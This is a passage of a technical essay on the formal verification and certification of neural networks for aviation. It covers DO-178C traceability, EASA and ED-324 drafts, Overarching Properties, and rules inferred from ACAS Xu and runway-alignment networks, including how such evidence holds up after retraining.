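None of these studies proves a property of a complete large language model. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that compact proofs and proved circuits still work only on small models, because the proof techniques are hard to scale. Prophecy mined rules from CLIP, which is larger than any of the models in these studies, but those rules had no proof either.

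*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to check claims about single circuits in transformers, rather than trying to verify arbitrary language models from end to end. One claim is that a circuit makes the same decision as a short reference program throughout a declared domain. Another is that the decision stays the same under every small change to certain internal values. Small circuits can go into the solver directly. The results hold only within the declared domain, and a proof about a circuit does not cover the rest of the model.

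*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies writing proofs by hand as the main bottleneck for larger models. It explores proofs based on crosscoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders, but does not yet construct a formal one. Writing proofs may soon be less of an obstacle, because AI systems can now do much of it. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) presents theorems about one-layer attention and uses the proof assistant Lean to guard against invented proofs. These theorems describe what the architecture can compute, not what a particular trained model does. For a trained model, even an excellent prover can find a short proof only if one exists, and if Gross and colleagues are right about unstructured errors, there may often be none.

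The other obstacle is defining the property exactly. The task of finding the largest of 20 numbers has an exact definition of both the right answer and the set of inputs, but no formula defines a good chatbot answer, and a chatbot's inputs are known only through samples of text. On a finite sample, running the model takes less work than proving anything about it. A compact proof is useful when there are too many inputs to try but an exact description covers them all, as with closing brackets correctly in every program up to a certain length. Giving sound medical advice would not meet these conditions.

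## Traceability of inferred properties under aircraft certification rules

An inferred property needs justification, unlike the claim that a transformer built to find the largest number should do so. Engineers who want to use an inferred property as evidence that an aircraft system is safe have to show which requirement it serves, and aviation has strict rules about how to do that.

### What traceability does in DO-178C

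DO-178C is the main standard for software on civil aircraft. Developers write high-level requirements and refine them into low-level requirements, which must be detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. According to *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023), the standard requires developers to trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests that check those lines, and the test results. The link between a requirement and its code can be as simple as a comment above a function with the requirement's number, as in an example from *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018).

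The links must run in both directions, from requirements to code and from code to requirements. Suppose a warning is required to sound when an aircraft taxis faster than 30 knots. If no code is linked to this requirement, it has not been implemented. If a line of code mutes the warning after ten seconds and no requirement mentions muting, the line is either unnecessary or does something nobody wanted. Testing could easily miss it, because testers write their tests from the requirements and would have no reason to wait ten seconds.

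Aravantinos and Diehl describe a trace as a pragmatic substitute for a proper argument. It doesn't prove that the code is right, but they say it at least makes engineers think about why each piece of code exists and shows assessors where to look for mistakes.

The amount of evidence developers need for a function depends on the worst effect its failure could have. Level A applies if the failure would be catastrophic, level B if hazardous, level C if major and level D if minor. The usual target for a catastrophic failure is a probability below one in a billion per flight hour.

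### Why learned weights break the chain

The small network G uses ten numbers to approximate the larger of two inputs. All ten serve that one requirement, and none can be justified alone. At (10, 0), G returns 10.853 instead of 10, but the weights that produce this error also help produce nearly correct answers elsewhere. A reviewer checking whether each weight serves a requirement would therefore find nothing wrong with G, although the same check exposes the muting line.

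Durand and colleagues, who worked on autonomous flight at the company Xwing, give further reasons. A large network has millions of parameters, and different ones matter for different inputs, so nobody can follow the effect of a single parameter on the output. The parameters' values come from data, not from physics or a requirement. The intermediate layers form representations that people can't interpret.

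The program that runs the network doesn't help with traceability, because it consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, and the same lines run whether the network avoids other aircraft or steers into them. Cofer argues that, for a neural network, structural coverage (the share of the code that tests execute) reaches 100% too easily to reveal unintended behaviour or missing requirements.

The UK's Military Aviation Authority (2025) also says that AI differs from ordinary software mainly in its low-level requirements and their verification. It says it can't yet prescribe a solution other than through the architecture of the surrounding system. One example would be a conventional backup that takes over when the network's output looks unsafe.

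### What engineers could trace instead

Cofer calls the traceability objectives "irrelevant" for machine learning because neither neurons and weights nor individual lines of code represent design choices that trace back to specific requirements. He rejects traceability only as a way of showing that training has introduced no unintended behaviour. In the process he outlines, developers must still show this by other means, and they still use requirements to define the operational design domain and the datasets.

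Aravantinos and Diehl explain that neural networks have no low-level requirements because engineers use them for tasks, such as "recognise obstacles", that they can't break down into steps precise enough to program. The nearest equivalent is what the training software needs to produce the network, namely the training dataset, the network's architecture and the training settings. The trace from a high-level requirement should therefore lead to the data.

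Aravantinos and Diehl propose tracing images to requirements through an intermediate document, the *domain coverage model*, which divides the domain into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Each image is linked to a part, and each part to the requirement. Linking every image directly to the requirement "recognise obstacles in an urban context" would be easy but useless, since all the images would have the same link. A part with too many images is probably too broad to justify including any particular one, and a part with too few is probably too narrow to cover properly. Aravantinos and Diehl accept that engineers may only find the right level of detail after collecting some of the data.

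For a collision-avoidance network, the parts might be head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters. If no data traced to "overtaking", engineers would notice the gap, much as they would notice a requirement without code. Tracing to data therefore restores the check for omissions. It doesn't restore the check for behaviour that no requirement calls for, because engineers can't tell from the dataset what else the network learned, or even what it does in an overtaking encounter. An anonymous reviewer whose comments Aravantinos and Diehl print seems right to object that the proposal gives no confidence that the trained network fulfils its high-level requirements.

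They also propose tracing the engineers' decisions. Developers usually arrive at an architecture by trial and error, so each version should link to the previous one and to a measured score that shows the improvement. They admit that a developer could hide the failed attempts and present the last version as the first.

Links to internal features are a more ambitious option. Aravantinos and Diehl considered a version in which software would link each weight to the training examples that influenced it most. They rejected it because nobody could interpret the role of a single neuron, so a reviewer would understand neither end of the link. But they expected explainable AI to provide useful new traces as it developed. Durand and colleagues consider it unnecessary for certification to look inside the network, and prefer to test the whole system's performance. Cofer, however, lists inferring properties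 from neuron patterns among promising tools.

Gopinath and colleagues have since found rules for shadows and centre lines in a taxiing network, so the 2018 objection no longer applies to every internal value. But their rules cover only small groups of neurons, and several missed many of the images they were meant to detect. For now, an internal feature could support a trace for a named aspect of the scene, but it couldn't account for all of a network's weights.

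### What the authorities and the draft standard ask for

EASA has guidance and a proposal, but no AI rules in force yet. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that engineers may not be able to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking requirements down level by level, as they do for conventional systems. EASA's framework calls for defined requirements, verification, robustness tests, control over which versions are in use, and a clear link to the safety assessment. Developers must also control how they collect, select and label data. None of this requires a trace to individual weights. The ForMuLA project tested whether formal methods could provide evidence that such objectives are met.

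EASA's guidance for systems that assist people or cooperate with them dates from March 2024. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed new issue that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation, with comments open until 12 August. EASA is developing the formal rules separately and published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments on it closed in March and that EASA's responses were still pending in September. A second proposal is to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

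Industry and authorities are also writing a standard together, named ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, lists the loss of traceability from functional requirements to low-level design among the gaps the standard is meant to fill. The draft groups one or more models and the data processing they need into a single unit called a *machine learning constituent*. Engineers set requirements for this unit in the usual way, and a separate process for data and training applies inside it.

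The first issue of ED-324 would cover only functions up to level C, and only networks that are trained by supervised learning and do not change once in service. It would exclude networks trained by reinforcement learning and any collision-avoidance network whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The draft drew about 1,800 comments in its first ballot, and at that point the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

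### Overarching Properties

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA are considering another route for software that existing standards don't fit. Developers would argue that the product has three *Overarching Properties*. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, apply them to neural networks. The FAA sponsored the study, but it is research by a team from GE companies and doesn't represent FAA policy. The properties are:

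- *Intent.* The behaviour that the developers have defined is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour people want.
- *Correctness.* The product implements the defined behaviour under foreseeable operating conditions.
- *Innocuity.* Any part of the product that the defined behaviour doesn't require has no unacceptable impact.

Innocuity takes the place of the trace from code back to requirements. In ordinary software, developers can look for parts without a requirement and remove them or show that they are harmless. Paul and colleagues point out that developers can't always identify the parts of a neural network, let alone trace them. In their approach, engineers instead list the ways the network could contribute to a hazard, then write a requirement to reduce each risk, either for the network or for a component that receives its output.

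One example is a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. Each of three cameras feeds its own neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to it. The flight management system combines the three estimates and steers the aircraft. No single network can detect that it has given a wrong answer for an unfamiliar image, so one requirement is that the flight management system must announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

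This protects against independent errors. But if all three units run the same network, they may make the same mistake in the same conditions and agree with each other. Such a shared weakness is plausible, because the public model that Paul and colleagues use has an average squared error of 15.7 on night images, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in the other conditions. The argument for Innocuity also depends on the safety assessment having found every way to fail, which they concede is hard to prove.

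### What an inferred property would be in this scheme

In DO-178C, a *derived requirement* is one that arises during design and doesn't trace directly to a higher-level requirement. For example, a programmer may reasonably decide to average a noisy speed sensor over two seconds. No higher-level requirement calls for this, and it makes the taxi-speed warning sound later. The safety assessment was based on the higher-level requirements, so the people who carried it out don't know about the delay. Developers must therefore pass derived requirements, and the reasons for them, on to the safety assessment.

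Paul and colleagues write a derived requirement that the runway network's training data must include artificial variations covering all known, non-malicious changes to the input that can affect the output. They link this requirement to the hazard of a dangerously misleading steering correction. Because the requirement applies to the training data rather than the network's behaviour, a developer could meet it in full and still get a network that misreads the runway.

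An inferred property that engineers want to keep could enter the same category, since it too arises during development and has no parent requirement. But someone must first decide that the system *ought* to behave this way, because the network's existing behavior explains where the property came from without justifying it as a requirement.

The property must also be stated in terms that a safety assessor can judge. An assessor cannot judge the hazard of "neuron 12 is off and neuron 40 is on", but can judge the same rule expressed as distances and angles. For a network that takes camera images as input, the property would have to use a concept predicate, and engineers would need separate evidence that the predicate detects the concept it is named after.

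Other inferred properties don't need to become requirements. The neuron pattern that shortened a proof for ACAS Xu was a step between an input condition and an advisory that people had specified, so it belongs with the verification results. A property that describes a fault belongs in a problem report. Behaviour that nobody required and that seems harmless is harder to handle. A programmer could delete it from ordinary code, but it usually can't be removed from a network, so engineers would have to argue for its Innocuity.

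### A trace for a collision-avoidance rule

One of the rules that Gopinath and colleagues found in an ACAS Xu network can serve as an example. If the intruder is 48,608 feet away, directly behind the drone, and flying in nearly the opposite direction, the network advises "clear of conflict" at any speed of either aircraft. Experts confirmed the rule. A complete trace from the data to a requirement might contain these records:

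| Link | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Dataset version | The inputs used to find the rule and a checksum, a short code that changes if the file does |
| Model version | Checksum of the weights, architecture, training settings |
| Pattern | Listed neurons with their on/off states, and the support in this dataset |
| Rule | The same condition in feet and radians |
| Proof | Query, verifier and its version, type of arithmetic, answer |
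| Expert confirmation | Who reviewed the rule, what they saw, and why they accepted it |
| Requirement | Wording, parent requirement or "derived", outcome of the safety assessment |
| Verification | Proofs and tests for the requirement as finally worded |

The experts' reason is the most important entry, and here it can be independent of the network. Let α be the angle between the intruder's position and the point directly behind the drone, and β the angle between the intruder's heading and the line that leads straight away from the drone. If both aircraft fly straight, the distance between them grows at the rate

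v_drone · cos α + v_intruder · cos β.

In the rule, α is almost zero and β is about 18°, so the rate is roughly v_drone + 0.95·v_intruder. This is positive at any speed, which explains why the speeds don't matter.

The rule is too narrow to be a useful requirement because it fixes three inputs at exact values. Engineers might instead write: "If the intruder is at least 40,000 feet away, within 15° of directly behind, and flying within 30° of the opposite direction, the system shall advise clear of conflict." Then α is at most 15° and β at most 45°, so both cosines are positive and the aircraft still move apart at any speed. The calculation assumes straight flight, so a safety assessor would probably ask about a drone in the middle of a turn.

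The proof of the original rule doesn't cover this wider requirement, so the engineers need a new proof that covers all 45 networks in the system, not just the one the rule came from. This is a modest amount of work with current verifiers. If a verifier finds a counterexample, the engineers have to decide whether the network is wrong or the requirement is too broad.

If a higher-level requirement already tells developers to avoid unnecessary alerts, the new requirement is an ordinary refinement of it. Otherwise, it is a derived requirement and goes to the safety assessment. Either way, once the requirement is in place, the neuron pattern is no longer needed to show compliance, but it stays in the record to explain how the engineers found the requirement.

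When a property is inferred from a trained network, the requirement comes after the network, which is unusual. This order alone doesn't disqualify the property, because according to Aravantinos and Diehl, DO-178C doesn't prescribe the order in which developers produce their documents, as long as the final set is consistent.

A larger problem is that each trace covers only a small part of the network's behaviour. Engineers could complete a thousand traces and still know nothing about the encounters in between. The closest equivalent of code that traces to no requirement would be a region of the operational design domain where no requirement restricts the advisory. Engineers could map these regions and examine the largest first if the network has five inputs, but they would have no practical way to do so if its input is a camera image.

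### The circularity argument

Someone might object that the whole procedure is circular:

1. The engineers read the property from the model.
2. The model therefore satisfies the property by construction.
3. A check is evidence that a model does what people intended only if the model is more likely to fail the check when it does something else.
4. So passing the check shows nothing about intent.

The first premise applies to rules read from a network's own neurons, but not to rules mined from recorded outcomes or older algorithms, since a network can break those rules.

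The second premise is too strong as stated. A pattern that held on every recorded input can still have a counterexample, so a proof provides new information. But the proof shows only how far the observed behaviour extends, and faulty behaviour can extend as far as correct behaviour. Replacing "by construction" with "regardless of whether the behaviour is intended" repairs the premise, and the argument then holds.

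The third premise is a basic rule of evidence. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that a network behaves as they want in some region. If the proof would succeed whether or not it does, they should still be 90% confident afterwards. The conclusion therefore holds for a rule read from the model if the successful proof is the only evidence. The replies to the argument all introduce other evidence.

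#### Expert review

An expert's approval of a rule is informative because the expert could have rejected it. Suppose engineers are 90% confident in a rule, and experts accept 95% of good rules and 20% of bad ones. Approval then raises the engineers' confidence to about 98%. If experts instead accept 80% of bad rules because they look plausible, approval raises it only to about 91%. The value of the review depends almost entirely on how often experts reject bad rules, which none of the studies of ACAS Xu or TaxiNet discussed here measured.

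Engineers could measure it by mixing some deliberately false rules into the list. They could also show the expert only the encounter and ask for the right advisory before revealing the network's. Both would take up time that is already short. The trees for a single ACAS Xu network gave about 45,000 patterns. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take one expert about 3,750 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work, and there are 44 more networks.

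#### Independent data

Durand and colleagues recommend that a separate team keep a certification dataset that the developers never see. Paul and colleagues similarly require the data for qualifying a network to be logically independent of the data for developing it. If the labels in such a set agree with a rule, this is evidence about intent, because the labels could have contradicted the rule.

The set must contain inputs to which the rule applies. The rule about the distant intruder fixes three inputs at exact values, so almost no independent encounter will match it. Engineers can test the wider requirement on a sample of matching encounters.

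The labels also need a source other than the network and, ideally, other than its training data. Researchers trained the experimental ACAS Xu networks to imitate a large table of precomputed scores. Fresh entries from that table would show whether a network had copied it faithfully, but a mistake in the table would appear in both the network and the labels. The calculation of how fast the two aircraft separate would not carry over the table's mistakes.

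#### Conflict with a stated requirement

Suppose engineers prove that the network advises "clear of conflict" throughout some region, and a requirement demands a turn in part of that region. Satisfying the inferred property is not evidence that the model behaves well, but in this case it proves that the model violates the requirement.

This only works where a requirement exists, and then a verifier could check the requirement directly. Cofer describes such a check on a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The verifier Marabou confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It also showed that the aircraft doesn't turn away from an incoming intruder at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended. The engineers had supplied the properties, so the flaw was found without inference. They could still use an inferred rule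 afterwards to see how large the faulty region is.

#### Finding unintended behaviour

Property inference is more useful where nobody has thought to write a requirement. A rule that the video network Pensieve avoids two of its six bitrates would have been useless as a specification, but it would have alerted engineers to a weakness that other researchers found and fixed.

The circularity argument doesn't apply to this use, because the engineers learn from the rule's content, not from whether the network satisfies it. The argument does rule out using properties inferred from a network as that network's acceptance test. If a developer extracted a thousand rules from a network, proved them all and submitted the proofs as evidence of safety, the proofs would establish how the network behaves but not whether that behavior is safe.

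### After retraining or a change of data

The networks covered by the draft standard don't learn in service, so each retraining produces a new model version that needs its own evidence. How much of the old trace survives depends on what changed:

| Link | Retrained network | New image processing, same network | Wider operating conditions, same network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | New version | Process the data again | Add the new conditions |
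| Neuron pattern | Lost | Same formula, but other scenes may match it | Unchanged |
| Proof | Run again | True of the network, perhaps not of the scenes | Valid in the old region only |
| Expert confirmation | Stands | Stands | Review again |
| Requirement | Stands | Stands | May need extending |

The neuron pattern is the most fragile link because it is specific to one model. A requirement about distances and angles keeps its meaning when the model changes, and engineers can reuse the query file. This is a strong practical reason to restate rules in terms of inputs before anything else depends on them.

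Even modest changes to the training data can greatly alter a model's behaviour. Paul and colleagues reproduce results for several runway networks that share an architecture but were trained on images from different conditions. The network trained on morning images had an average squared error of 2.3 in the morning and 103.4 at night. Training on all conditions cut the night error to 15.7 but raised the morning error to 3.2. A property proved for the morning network might therefore fail after retraining, even for morning images, although the new network is better overall.

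Engineers can sometimes keep a proof after a very small update to the network. Suppose they have proved that "clear of conflict" beats every other advisory by at least 0.5 throughout a region. If they can also prove that no score there differs by more than 0.1 between the old and new networks, the lead shrinks by at most 0.2 and "clear of conflict" still ranks first. This second proof requires a query about both networks. After full retraining, the scores will rarely be that close, and it is simpler to prove the property again for the new network.

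Retraining also partly removes the circularity, because the new network isn't guaranteed by construction to satisfy the old network's properties. If it fails a property that experts confirmed for a reason, such as the growing distance between the aircraft, the new network is probably wrong. If the property only recorded what the old network did, the failure shows a change in behaviour, which may be the improvement that the engineers retrained it for.

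#### Changes outside the network

Before a camera image reaches the runway network, a program crops it, shrinks it, converts it to grey, divides it into 128 squares and averages the 16 brightest pixels in each. The program then shifts all the values so that their average is 0.5. If an update changed the averaging, the weights and every theorem about them would stay the same. But the same runway would now produce different inputs, and a box that used to contain images of a left turn might contain something else. Paul and colleagues therefore require identical processing during development, qualification and use, and warn that verified properties may otherwise no longer hold.

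Data can also become outdated while the software stays the same. If the drone starts to fly among much slower aircraft, the old proofs still hold, but only for the old range of speeds. The experts may have accepted a rule with the old traffic in mind, so they need to review it. Aravantinos and Diehl assumed a fixed dataset and left this problem open, though they note that engineers might have to explain what each new piece of data adds.

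Durand and colleagues suggest treating every change to the data, including correcting labels and removing recordings from an old sensor, as a formal engineering change. Developers should also record the software versions, random seeds and starting weights so that they can reproduce an earlier model. For certification, Durand and colleagues ask at minimum for the trace of the finished model and of the certification dataset, since the same training data could produce many different models.

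When a property fails on an example in the certification dataset, the developers may add that example to the training data and retrain. They have then seen part of the data reserved for evaluating their work, and the new network will probably satisfy the property on that example whether or not it has learned the general rule. The separate team would have to replace the example with new ones of the same kind before the next model version arrives.
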